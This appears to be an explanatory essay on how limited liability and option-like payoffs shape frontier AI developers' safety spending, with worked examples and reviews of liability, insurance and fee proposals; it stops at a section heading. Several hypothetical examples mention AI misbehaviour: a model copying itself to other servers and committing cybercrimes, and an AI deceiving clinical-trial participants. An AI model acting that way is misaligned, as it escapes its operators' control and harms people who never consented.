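# Limited liability, option-like payoffs and risk-taking in AI firms

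## Limited liability and why a share resembles an option

Limited liability is the rule that a company's shareholders can lose the money they put in but owe nothing more for its debts or for the harm it does. If a company with assets worth $1 billion causes $5 billion of damage, the people it injured can collect from the company and its insurers, but generally not from the shareholders' savings. The shareholders' gains have no matching limit. Economists have long concluded that owners can therefore profit from a gamble that loses money overall, if others bear enough of the loss. Some critics now apply that reasoning to frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose models, because they fear harms larger than any company could pay for. The reasoning started with ordinary borrowing, and it changes in an important way when the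 people bearing the loss are not lenders.

Companies existed before limited liability, which English companies could generally obtain only from 1855. California held shareholders liable for their proportional share of company debts until 1931, apparently without crippling its industry. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991) recount this history in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* as part of their argument for abolishing limited liability for torts, which are wrongs such as negligent injury for which a court awards damages.

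One common defence of limited liability is that few people would buy a handful of shares if doing so put their whole wealth at stake. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, found this defence incomplete because limited liability only moves the risk of unpaid debts to the creditors. They offered a different explanation. If every General Motors shareholder were liable for the company's debts, each would have to monitor those debts and the wealth of the other shareholders, who might be unable to pay their part. It could easily be cheaper to pay creditors a higher interest rate to carry the risk. This is a good explanation where creditors can charge for the risk, but it hardly applies to people who never lent the company anything.

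The owners also do not have to leave much in the company for such people to collect. LoPucki (2026) points out in *Against Limited Liability* that no generally applicable US law requires a business to hold a minimum amount of capital or buy liability insurance.

### Who gets paid when a company fails

When a company cannot pay everyone, the order of payment decides who loses. Secured creditors, who hold particular assets as collateral, collect from those assets first. Lenders and suppliers without collateral come later. As Hansmann and Kraakman explain, people with damages claims stand alongside these unsecured creditors in US bankruptcy, and each receives the same fraction of what the company owes them. Shareholders come last and take whatever remains. (Courts do sometimes leave them a little even when the creditors have not recovered everything, as Jensen and Meckling had heard from practitioners.)

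Suppose a failed company has assets worth 100. It owes 60 to a bank with collateral, 40 to bondholders without any, and 160 to people it injured. The bank takes its 60. The remaining 40 has to cover claims of 200, so the other claimants get a fifth of what they are owed. The bondholders get 8 and the injured get 32, which leaves the injured 128 short. The shareholders get nothing, and they would also have got nothing if the damages had been ten times as large.

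### The share as an option

Write V for the value of the company's assets on the day its debts fall due, and D for the amount it owes. If V is larger than D, the shareholders pay the debts and keep the difference. If V is smaller, they walk away and the creditors divide what there is. So the shareholders receive

max(V − D, 0),

that is, V − D or zero, whichever is greater. The creditors receive the rest, which is D or V, whichever is smaller.

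A call option has the same payoff. It gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price on or before a set date. On its last day, an option to buy a share for $100 is worth $30 if the share trades at $130, and nothing if it trades at $70. Black and Scholes (1973) drew the comparison in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, which also set out their formula for valuing options. They imagined a company with bonds due in ten years, when it would sell all its assets, repay the bondholders if it could and give the rest to the shareholders. In effect, the bondholders own the assets, and the shareholders hold an option to buy them back for the face value of the bonds. Merton (1973), in *On the pricing of corporate debt*, applied the idea to valuing the debt itself.

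The comparison matters because of how volatility affects an option's value. ACCA's *application of option pricing to valuation of firms*, a guide from an accountancy body, lists the five inputs to that value: the value of the underlying asset, its volatility, the exercise price, the time left and the risk-free interest rate. Higher volatility usually makes an asset less attractive to a cautious buyer, but it makes an option on that asset worth more.

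A simple example shows why. A company owes 100, and its assets are equally likely to end up a fixed amount above or below their average. The table gives the shareholders' average payoff when that amount is 10 and when it is 50.

| Average value of assets | Shareholders' average payoff, swing of 10 | Shareholders' average payoff, swing of 50 | Gain from the larger swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
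| 80 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 100 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| 120 | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In the middle row, the large swing leaves the assets at 150 or 50. The shareholders get 50 in the good case and zero in the bad one, so 25 on average. The assets are worth no more than before, but the shareholders keep all of the extra gain while the creditors take the extra loss. In the bottom row, the assets end at 250 or 150, and the company can pay its debts either way. The shareholders gain or lose 50, which averages to zero. In the top row, even the good case only just covers the debt.

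A claim of this kind has what economists call a convex payoff, meaning that it gains more from a good outcome than it loses from an equally bad one, so wider uncertainty raises its value. The convexity comes entirely from the kink where V equals D. When V is far above D, a share behaves like ownership of the assets minus a fixed debt. Black and Scholes described an option the same way when its underlying stock trades well above the exercise price. The holder is almost sure to exercise such an option, so it is worth roughly the stock price minus the present value of the exercise price, and volatility has little effect on its value.

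For ordinary business risks, this weakens the argument when it is applied to rich companies with little debt. The argument can still apply to a tail risk, meaning a small probability of a very large loss, because a disaster can raise D as well as lower V. Suppose a company has assets of 500 and no debt, so that no normal bad year brings it close to insolvency, but it runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident for which it would owe 50,000. The expected loss to the world is 50, but the expected loss to shareholders is only 0.5, since they can lose no more than the 500. The difference depends on how likely the accident is and how far the damage would exceed the assets, while the general volatility of the business matters very little.

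### Risk-shifting

The option comparison shows that owners benefit from risk, but not that they will seek it. Jensen and Meckling argued that they will, by asking why nobody runs a large company on borrowed money alone. They observed that no one would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in $10,000, because the owner would have every reason to pick long shots, like a poker player betting borrowed money with only a small stake of his own.

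In their model, an owner-manager chooses between two projects that cost the same and have the same market value, but one has more variable results. If he chooses before selling claims on the project, he does not care which one he takes. If he sells bonds by promising to take the steadier project, he gains by then switching to the more variable one, because his shares rise in value and the bonds fall by the same amount. Finance writers call this risk-shifting, or asset substitution when the losers are lenders.

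So far the switch only moves money from one pocket to another. But the owner may still want to switch when the riskier project is worth less in total. Jensen and Meckling's condition comes down to this:

owners' gain = value taken from the lenders − value destroyed.

As long as the amount taken exceeds the amount destroyed, the owners come out ahead.

For example, suppose a firm owes 100 and can choose between two projects. The safe project will pay 110 for certain, while the risky one is equally likely to pay 180 or nothing. Assume that interest can be ignored and that the owners care only about their average payoff.

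| | Safe project | Risky project, success | Risky project, failure | Risky project, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 110 | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Lenders | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Owners | 10 | 80 | 0 | 40 |

The risky project is worth 20 less than the safe one, but it raises the owners' expected payoff from 10 to 40. The lenders' expected payoff falls by 50, of which 30 goes to the owners and 20 is lost.

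The result depends heavily on how much the firm owes. With debts of 20 instead of 100, the owners would expect 90 from the safe project and 80 from the risky one, so they would choose the safe one. They would prefer the risky project only if debts exceeded 40. Owners have much less reason to gamble when a lot of their own money ranks behind the creditors' claims. This is one basis for the argument from franchise value, the worth of the future profits that ruin would destroy.

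Jensen and Meckling quote the economists Fama and Miller, who had worked through a similar example but doubted that the conflict mattered much in practice. Fama and Miller reasoned that investments that raise a company's value by more than they cost generally help shareholders and also make the debts safer. Jensen and Meckling replied that this was an empirical question. That seems right, because the algebra proves that the temptation can exist but does not show how often managers face it or give in to it. Jensen and Meckling also acknowledge that the Black–Scholes formula does not strictly apply once the way a firm finances itself changes what its assets are worth, so they used it here to build intuition.

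### Lenders and involuntary creditors

A bank that expects the owners in the example to take the risky project will pay only about 50 for a promise of 100, because that is the average repayment it expects. The owners then hold 50 in cash and shares worth 40, or 90 in all. If they could have committed to the safe project, they would have raised 100 and held shares worth 10, or 110 in all. The difference of 20 is the value that the risky project destroys, and the owners now bear that loss. They would pay up to 20 for a credible way to commit to the safe project.

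This less quoted half of Jensen and Meckling explains much of ordinary commercial practice. Interest rates include a premium for the chance of default. Loan agreements contain covenants, which are promises that, for example, limit dividends and further borrowing or require the firm to keep a minimum amount of working capital. Dividend covenants guard against the extreme case Black and Scholes described, in which a company sells all its assets, pays the proceeds to its shareholders and leaves the bondholders with a claim on a company that owns nothing. Collateral puts particular assets out of other creditors' reach. Owners may volunteer audited accounts if they can produce the information more cheaply than the lenders could.

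None of this works perfectly. A covenant that ruled out every risky choice would have to cover nearly every operating decision, which would leave the lenders running the firm. But lenders who price the remaining risk correctly do not lose on average, because they charge higher interest to cover it. The owners therefore bear the cost of their own remaining incentive to take risks.

An involuntary creditor is someone a company owes money because it harmed them, and who never agreed to the risk or set a price for it. A standard example is a person living downstream of a chemical plant. Hansmann and Kraakman stress that such people cannot examine a company's finances before it injures them, or demand payment for the chance that it will be unable to compensate them. The owners alone decide how much property to expose to these creditors' claims. If injured strangers take the lenders' place in the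 example, nobody offers 50 instead of 100, so the owners keep their gain of 30 and have no financial reason to restrict themselves.

Borrowing can make the position of these strangers worse. Because secured lenders collect first, every dollar of equity that a company replaces with a secured loan is a dollar less for the people it might injure. Lenders monitor the company to protect themselves, and a lender with good collateral need not worry much about accidents that would ruin everyone else. Hansmann and Kraakman note that if injured people ranked ahead of all lenders, the lenders would have to charge for the risk of accidents, and borrowing would lose this attraction.

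The line between the two groups is somewhat blurred. Cheng (2014), in *An Economic Analysis of Limited Shareholder Liability in Contractual Claims*, rejects the common argument that people who contract with a company deserve no further protection because they had a chance to negotiate, and would make the shareholders of closely held firms liable to them too. Hansmann and Kraakman instead draw the line by asking whether the victim could reasonably have assessed the danger beforehand and declined to deal with the company. On that test, a bank that licenses an AI model under a negotiated contract is a voluntary creditor if the model fails, while a patient whose hospital shuts down because criminals used the model to attack its network is an involuntary one. A consumer who clicked through the terms of service falls between them, probably closer to the patient if few users could have understood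 the danger.

LoPucki lists AI with cyber-warfare and virus laboratories among the technologies he thinks capable of ever-larger disasters. The catastrophes that people fear from AI would fall mostly on those who had no contract with the developer. The AI version of the argument therefore rests on what lawyers call the judgment-proof problem, in which a company that could not pay the damages a court would award has too little reason to avoid causing the harm. The lending example is not enough by itself, because prices and covenants do much to restrain the borrower.

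### The floor, the upside and the manager's pay

Limited losses, enormous possible gains and the way executives or investors earn their money can each separately push AI companies towards risk. Discussions of risk-taking often conflate them, but a remedy for one may leave the others in place.

Limited liability puts a floor under the owners' losses, and that floor is the only reason they prefer the risky project in the example. Without it, they would have to cover the missing 100 when the risky project fails, so their payoff would be a gain of 80 or a loss of 100. That averages to a loss of 10, against a certain gain of 10 from the safe project, so they would choose the safe one.

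A large enough upside can make a risky project attractive even without a floor on the owners' losses. Suppose a third project pays 400 or nothing, again with equal chance. It is worth 200 on average, far more than 110, and owners who had to cover every unpaid debt would still expect 100 from it. They will take it if they are willing to bear the swings, and nothing is wrong with that choice if nobody outside the firm is harmed. A huge prize can therefore draw people into AI development even under full liability. Limited liability still matters, however, to whether they then spend too little on avoiding accidents.

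Pay also affects the choice of project, because the person who makes it may not own the firm. A manager with a tenth of the shares prefers the risky project, as the owners do, because it gives the manager an expected 4, compared with 1 from the safe project. A manager on a fixed salary who would lose the job if the firm failed tends to prefer the safe one. Jensen and Meckling noted that managers with skills specific to one firm, or poor prospects elsewhere, have reason to avoid bankruptcy even when the shareholders would rather take the risk. Fund managers who receive a share of profits without sharing the losses also have a convex payoff, even when the companies they invest in have no debt.

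## The view that limited liability pays AI firms to run catastrophic risks

Critics who think limited liability makes AI companies dangerous start from the judgment-proof problem. Their argument assumes only that the worst harm a company might do exceeds what it could pay, and that the people who set its safety budget put the owners' financial interests first. It does not depend on reckless managers or heavy borrowing.

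### Shavell's model

The standard model comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and L the harm the accident would do. More care makes an accident less likely, but each further dollar helps less than the one before. Society wants the lowest total of spending and expected harm, so it wants to minimise

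x + p(x)L.

Now suppose the company has assets W and faces strict liability, which means it must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. Its owners lose L or W, whichever is smaller. If they care only about their average result, they minimise

x + p(x)min(L, W).

The two formulas are the same as long as the company could pay for the accident. Once the harm L exceeds the company's assets W, the owners spend too little on care. They stop when another dollar of care would save them less than a dollar, even if it would still save society almost L/W dollars. If the harm is ten times the company's assets, they turn down precautions that would prevent almost $10 of expected harm for each dollar spent. In Shavell's model, care rises with assets, and a company with few enough assets takes no care.

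The limit on losses also affects whether a company takes up a dangerous activity. Shavell imagines an electric utility with assets of $100 million deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The owners go ahead if the plant earns them more than the cost of care plus the expected loss of their $100 million, even if the expected harm to others is much larger than the profit. An AI company faces a similar choice when it decides whether to train or release a model.

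Having few assets can also encourage a company to take more care. Shavell treated care as effort, but companies mostly pay for it in cash, which victims can then no longer collect. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, recounts the economist T. Randolph Beard's argument that this makes care cheaper for a company with few assets. The owners lose the money spent on care only if no accident happens, since after an accident it would have gone to victims anyway. With a 1% chance of an accident, though, the discount is only one cent in the dollar, so it hardly matters for rare catastrophes.

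### A $20 billion safety measure

Suppose an AI company has assets of $1.5 trillion. A safety measure costs $20 billion and cuts the chance of a $5 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%. Society gains 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion, so the measure is worth buying. The owners gain 1% of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion, so the measure leaves them $5 billion worse off. They would break even only if the company had $2 trillion to lose.

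If the measure cost less than $15 billion, the owners would buy it unprompted, and if it cost more than $50 billion, it would not be worth buying even for society. The owners' interests conflict with society's when the price is between those figures, and that range widens as the possible harm grows. If the disaster would do $20 trillion of damage, the measure would be worth $200 billion to society but still only $15 billion to the owners.

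The result also depends on the rule the courts apply. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. If the courts would count the $20 billion measure as part of reasonable care, a company that skips it has a 2% chance of losing $1.5 trillion, an expected loss of $30 billion. A company that buys it owes nothing, even if the disaster happens. The measure costs less than the expected loss it avoids, so the owners buy it even though they could never pay for the full harm. Shavell proved more generally that a negligence rule can lead companies to take proper care even when their assets are smaller than the harm they might do.

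This answer to the critics depends on courts being able to say what proper care means for a frontier model. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has written several papers on AI and liability, doubts that they can. He points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that after a road accident a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth making in such a large car. Similarly, he expects that an AI developer that ran the standard tests would probably escape liability if a criminal got round the model's safeguards and used it for an enormous scam, even if the engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Even the best precautions now known may be inadequate, and no one would owe damages for the decision to build the system.

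Weil therefore wants courts to apply strict liability, as they do to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. This would make developers pay for harm that no established precaution would have prevented. But a company's lack of assets reduces its care most under strict liability, so Weil's proposal needs an additional measure for disasters that the company could not pay for.

### Why owners prefer to prevent small accidents

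The limit on losses also distorts the choice between safety measures. The table compares three measures, each costing $20 billion, for the same company with $1.5 trillion.

| Measure | Average harm prevented | Average saving to owners |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent 25 accidents that would each do $1 billion of harm | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| Cut the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by one percentage point | $50 billion | $15 billion |
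| Reduce the harm from a disaster with a 1% chance from $5 trillion to $2 trillion | $30 billion | $0 |

All three measures are worth more to society than they cost, and the two aimed at disasters are worth the most. But the owners would buy only the one against ordinary accidents. They would pay the full cost of a billion-dollar accident, but only 30 cents for each dollar of harm in a $5 trillion disaster. Containing the disaster so that damages fell from $5 trillion to $2 trillion would save them nothing, because either amount would ruin the company. As Weil puts it, once an award would bankrupt a company, further harm is irrelevant to its financial interests. This weakens the owners' financial reason to pay for emergency shutdown procedures and other precautions that mainly stop a disaster from getting worse.

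Customers push companies in the same direction. Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers can stop buying a product when they learn it is dangerous, so a company has some reason to protect them even where the law is weak. Outsiders can't put this pressure on the company. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing, before anyone has bought access to it, and commits several major cybercrimes.

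The distortion is smaller where one measure guards against both kinds of accident. A better way to detect that a model is deceiving its operators might prevent an embarrassing fraud as well as a catastrophe, and a company might pay for it just to prevent the fraud. Owners have the least self-interested reason to fund precautions that are useful only in a catastrophe.

### Who applies the argument to AI

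Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, describes the risk from frontier AI as a negative externality, a harm that a company's activity imposes on other people. A government can tax carbon emissions because it can measure them and roughly estimate the cost of the damage each tonne does, which nobody can do for the risk that a particular decision at an AI company adds. But Weil expects that victims could often trace harm from AI back to a developer, which would make liability a better tool than a tax.

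Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. If he is right, ordinary damages that a company could pay would cover only the smaller part of that harm.

In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers about SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier AI, Anthropic said it preferred a law that held companies responsible for actual catastrophes to one that enforced rules before any harm occurred. Weil replied that the threat of damages can do little to deter harms that would bankrupt the company or stop the courts from working.

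Ben Gil Friedman, a law student, proposes making AI companies liable for each other's disasters. His paper *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A company with a market value of $1.5 trillion could in principle pay for the hurricane, but for less than a tenth of the pandemic, and victims might not be able to turn all of that value into cash. Potential claims have already reached this scale outside AI. According to *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, the drug company Purdue Pharma faced at least $40 trillion of potential claims over the painkiller OxyContin before its bankruptcy case reached the Supreme Court.

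Friedman blames competition as well as limited assets. He argues that a company that moves computing power from building better models to safety risks losing ground to a rival that does not. He adds that regulators cannot keep up with the technology. A developer that could pay any damages would still feel pressure to race, although it would have more to lose by doing so.

Cristian Trout has written several papers on insuring AI and has worked for an AI insurance company since at least 2025. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) suggests that the most successful AI developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. Economists call this a winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much. Developers that underestimate the risks would spend too little on safety even if they had enough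 assets to pay for every possible harm.

LoPucki thinks owners will deliberately keep their assets out of victims' reach. He says even the largest businesses increasingly put dangerous operations in thinly funded subsidiaries, collect the profits as dividends and abandon the subsidiary if it fails. A business that holds enough capital or insurance to pay for its accidents is then at a disadvantage against competitors that don't. This seems to describe a small AI developer that rents its computers better than a company whose models and data centres make up much of its value. The owners of the second kind of company would lose a great deal if it failed.

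*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes a hypothetical example from the policy writer Dean Ball, in which an attacker uses an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage when the company is worth $800 billion. Ball concluded that because a catastrophe would destroy the company anyway, it has little incentive to avoid one if doing so costs significant money today.

Baker agrees about the problem but thinks "little incentive" is too strong. He assumes that damages above $400 billion would make no further difference to the owners, because much of the company's value would disappear before victims could collect it. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the expected harm is $500 million. The owners would bear $40 million of that, so they would still spend something to avoid it.

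He then takes into account that the first precautions do the most good. His figures fit a curve on which every $20 million spent makes the attack ten times less likely. The company would choose to spend $13.3 million, whereas the best amount for society would be $35.2 million. The company would therefore spend more than a third of that amount, even though its owners bear less than a tenth of the harm. Spending the other $22 million would still reduce expected harm by about $100 million. The size of the gap therefore depends on how quickly the benefits of safety spending diminish, which nobody knows for catastrophic AI risks.

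### Making the owners pay

Most of these writers also propose a way to make the company or the people behind it bear the loss they would otherwise escape. In the $20 billion example, the owners would buy the measure only if they faced another $500 billion of possible loss, or an equivalent charge in advance.

The most direct approach is to remove limited liability. Hansmann and Kraakman proposed in 1991 that each shareholder should owe a part of the unpaid damages proportional to their holding. After the $5 trillion disaster, the company's $1.5 trillion would leave $3.5 trillion of damages unpaid. A shareholder with $1,500 of stock before the disaster would lose it and owe another $3,500. If all the shareholders could pay, they would together bear the full harm, so the safety measure would be worth the full $50 billion to them.

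Unlike a rule that makes every shareholder liable for the whole debt, this arrangement would still let small investors spread their money across many companies without worrying about whether the other shareholders could pay. But LoPucki objects that victims of a large company might have to bring hundreds of thousands of lawsuits to collect, and that investors could hold their shares through foreign companies that keep limited liability under foreign law.

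LoPucki would instead make whoever controls the company liable for its unpaid damages, but not ordinary shareholders. He builds on law professor Nina Mendelson's proposal to make controlling shareholders liable, but his version covers whoever actually exercises control, whether or not they hold shares. It applies to whoever was in control at the time of the wrongful act, so they could not escape liability by selling the company before the harm appears. Victims could usually collect through a single lawsuit.

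No individual could pay $3.5 trillion, but controller liability could still change the decision. Take a founder who owns a fifth of the company, a stake worth $300 billion, and has another $150 billion elsewhere. The founder's share of the cost of the safety measure is $4 billion. Under limited liability, cutting the chance of ruin by one percentage point saves the founder only $3 billion in expected losses, so the measure is not worth buying. If the founder would also lose the other $150 billion in a disaster, the saving rises to $4.5 billion and the founder buys it. Controller liability works here because it puts the founder's whole outside fortune at risk, while the other shareholders bear most of the cost of the measure. It would have less effect on a founder whose entire wealth is already in the company, and it is hard to say who would pay in a company that no person or group controls.

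One objection is that controllers would move abroad. LoPucki would have the US require them to accept the authority of its courts as a condition of doing business in the country, ban anyone who left a judgment unpaid, and impose diplomatic sanctions on countries that shield them. The ban would seriously threaten a company that needs American customers. However, the whole plan requires Congress to overturn a rule that LoPucki describes as firmly entrenched.

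### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would keep limited liability but charge companies for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system causes a harm that the company can pay for, and the way it happened suggests that the harm could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of the larger disaster.

In his example, an AI system that runs a clinical trial deceives people into taking part. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 people would receive another $20 million.

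The right award depends on how often near misses occur. If there are n near misses for every catastrophe with harm L, an award of L/n in each near miss makes the company's expected payments equal the expected harm. For a $5 trillion catastrophe, the award would be $5 billion with 1,000 near misses and $500 billion with ten. With only two, it would be $2.5 trillion, more than the company in the example has. Weil accepts this limit, saying that with only ten near misses for every catastrophe, even punitive damages are unlikely to make developers act on the most extreme risks, and that new models might then need some system of prior approval.

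Current law is also an obstacle, because courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to award a large multiple of the ordinary damages. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the ordinary damages. Weil replies that state courts or legislators could change the doctrine. He prefers legislation because companies will change their behaviour only if they know the rule in advance.

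Juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil proposes that jurors ask what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated at the time. Expert witnesses would help them choose a figure from a reasonable range. He points out that any policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how a particular system failed.

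Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, is not persuaded. He expects the estimates to vary widely between courts, and thinks developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than good safety research. It may also be hard to identify small accidents that reliably indicate a risk of catastrophe. If penalties were this noisy, a developer could not easily tell which changes to its systems would reduce them.

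More worryingly, developers might learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophes. A company might train its models to avoid the small deceptions that lead to lawsuits, without fixing whatever would make a more capable model dangerous. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that liability could create a strong incentive to do this. He proposes making the award depend heavily on how much measures against the small harm would also reduce the large risk. That is the right quantity to use, but it may be harder to estimate than the chance of the catastrophe itself.

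### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make the owners pay every year for a loss that they would otherwise never bear. If the company had to insure against the whole $5 trillion, and the insurer charged exactly the expected harm, the premium would be $100 billion at a 2% chance of disaster. The safety measure would cost $20 billion but cut the premium to $50 billion, so the owners would buy it.

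Owners who care only about their average result would buy no cover at all voluntarily because, as Shavell showed, part of the premium would pay for harm that they could otherwise leave to the victims. In the example, that harm is $3.5 trillion out of $5 trillion, so it accounts for 70 cents of every dollar of premium. This is why proposals of this kind make insurance compulsory.

Shavell also identified the main weakness, which is that an insurer can only lower the premium for care it can see. He describes a utility with a net worth of $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for its nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, better training does not lower the premium, and after an accident the insurer pays. The utility may then take less care than it would without insurance, when it would at least have its own $200 million to lose. Shavell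 (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, also concluded that requiring insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weakens care when they cannot.

Trout replies that insurers would have no long record of past catastrophes on which to base their prices, so they would have to model how a disaster might happen and inspect AI developers' precautions. He points to nuclear power, where insurers send specialised engineers to inspect plants. One insurer, which is owned by utilities, also requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the nuclear regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

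The comparison is encouraging but not conclusive, because inspectors know a good deal about how a reactor fails, while the causes of a catastrophic AI failure are still being researched. Trout acknowledges that insurers in other industries have underpriced risks to win customers, and have even helped them hide information. In his 2025 paper he recommends an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages a single specialised insurer, preferably owned jointly by the developers. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurance company that it owns alone.

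Trout and Weil disagree most sharply about whether to cap the developer's liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for nuclear power in the United States, and Trout's 2024 proposal follows its example. He argues that a company's assets already limit what it can lose, so a cap well above that level, with compulsory insurance, would be an improvement. Without a cap, premiums might be unaffordable. He also suggests that a cap much above about $200 billion would not make companies more careful and would only lead them to develop less AI, although AI may greatly benefit people who do not pay for it.

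These recommendations conflict for a company with $1.5 trillion. A $200 billion cap would be far below what the company could lose, so the safety measure would save its owners only $2 billion (1% of the cap) instead of $15 billion. A cap would have to exceed $2 trillion to make the measure worth buying.

Weil rejects any cap on liability for AI. He thinks a cap makes sense if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to prevent catastrophes. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but no one yet knows how to do that for arbitrarily capable AI systems. He too supports compulsory insurance, with the required coverage rising as models become more dangerous. A developer could not release its model unless it found an affordable policy or persuaded its investors to put up enough capital to cover the risk themselves. If the government wants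 more AI development because of its wider benefits, Weil would have it subsidize that development directly and leave developers to bear their own risks.

Catastrophe bonds could supply some of the cover. A company, or its insurer, sells a bond to investors and places their money in a separate account. If a defined disaster happens before the bond matures, the money pays for the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back, with extra interest for taking the risk. For a $10 billion bond with a 1% yearly chance of disaster, the extra interest would have to be at least $100 million a year to cover the investors' expected loss. Halving the chance would save the company at least $50 million a year, provided the investors believed the danger had fallen.

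The bond's main advantage is that the money is already set aside when the disaster happens, even if the company is bankrupt. But the contract must define an AI disaster precisely enough for everyone to agree on whether one has happened, which is much harder than defining a hurricane of a given strength. With a simple trigger, such as a certain number of deaths from an attack in which an AI model gave substantial help, people might agree on the amount of harm but still dispute the model's part in it. Investors would also need to buy 50 bonds of that size to supply the extra $500 billion in the example.

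### Fees for risks that no insurer will cover

For disasters that no insurer could cover, Trout suggests that the government act as the insurer. Developers would pay it a risk-based fee for each training run above a certain size. Because the fee is due in advance, it can affect a developer's decision even where nobody could collect damages afterwards.

If the fee equalled the expected harm, the company in the example would pay $50 billion less after buying the safety measure, so it would buy it. Trout contrasts this with the fees the US government charged nuclear operators, which depended only on a plant's maximum power output. An operator could lower its fee by designing a smaller plant, but not by running the plant more safely.

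The government would need a good estimate of the risk, and the developers have much of the relevant information. Trout would survey both the developers and independent experts, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an estimate and predicts the others' answers. Participants are paid most for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, honesty is then the best strategy as long as enough other participants are honest too.

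A developer would still want to understate the danger to keep its fee down. Trout would therefore ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee, ensure that independent experts heavily outnumbered developers, and fine companies that coordinated their answers. He acknowledges the method needs more testing.

A larger difficulty is that Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. His sample survey question is about how likely a disaster is for a model of a given size. A fee based only on effective compute would discourage large training runs but would not reward the company for the $20 billion measure, much as the nuclear fees did not reward careful operation. To reward such precautions, his proposal would need the individual developer fees he also mentions, and experts who could judge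 each company's precautions.

Trout would spend the money on safety research. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, explains that this research needs separate support because once a company publishes a safety technique, its rivals can use it without paying. Even a company that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would do too little of this research, because it would not count its rivals' improved safety as a benefit to itself. Trout's scheme would add public money to research projects that developers chose to fund, adding more to projects that several of them supported.

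### Making rival companies pay

Friedman's proposal would give AI companies a financial interest in each other's safety. If a disaster did more harm than the responsible company could pay for, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. He takes the idea from state insurance guaranty associations, through which insurers pay a failed competitor's claims.

Suppose the rivals of the $1.5 trillion company have another $2 trillion between them. The $20 billion safety measure is still worth only $15 billion to the company's owners, but it is also worth $20 billion to the rivals, since it reduces the chance that they will have to pay. If the company put in $10 billion and its rivals together put in the other $10 billion, they would all gain. Friedman hopes that companies would make such agreements, share safety tools and submit to outside audits. He suggests an exemption from antitrust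 law, which restricts agreements between competitors, to remove any doubt that they could legally do so.

However, the rivals would have to reach such an agreement. The proposal does not by itself increase what the responsible company stands to lose from its own disaster, so the company will still refuse the measure if its rivals cannot see the risk or cannot agree on who should pay. Rivals that keep their research secret from each other may struggle to do either.

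The more common worry is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the loss. Friedman mainly answers that rival AI companies would pay nothing until the responsible company had exhausted its own assets, so its owners would lose as much as they do now. He adds that strangers already bear the excess risk, and that the rivals are better able to do something about it.

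Friedman is less sure that the responsible company should always fail first. The company might be close to an important advance in safety, or its failure might let a less careful competitor buy its staff and technology. He therefore considers making rivals pay before the company fails, perhaps through loans to it. This would weaken the protection against moral hazard, because the owners could keep a company that had caused more damage than it could pay for. Each rival's contribution would depend on its estimated riskiness, which Friedman suggests calculating from its computing use, model size and AI revenue. Those figures mostly reflect a company's size, so a careful developer would get little credit for its care unless the formula also included safety audit results.

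## The view that venture funding pushes AI firms towards extreme outcomes

Venture capitalists buy stakes in young companies, lose money on many of them and make most of their profit on a few. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) argues that this leads them to push founders into riskier strategies than the founders would choose themselves. The theory is about who decides how much risk a company takes, so it would apply even to a company that could harm only its owners. It can explain catastrophic risk only in combination with the argument about harms that a company cannot pay for.

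### Why a few companies matter so much

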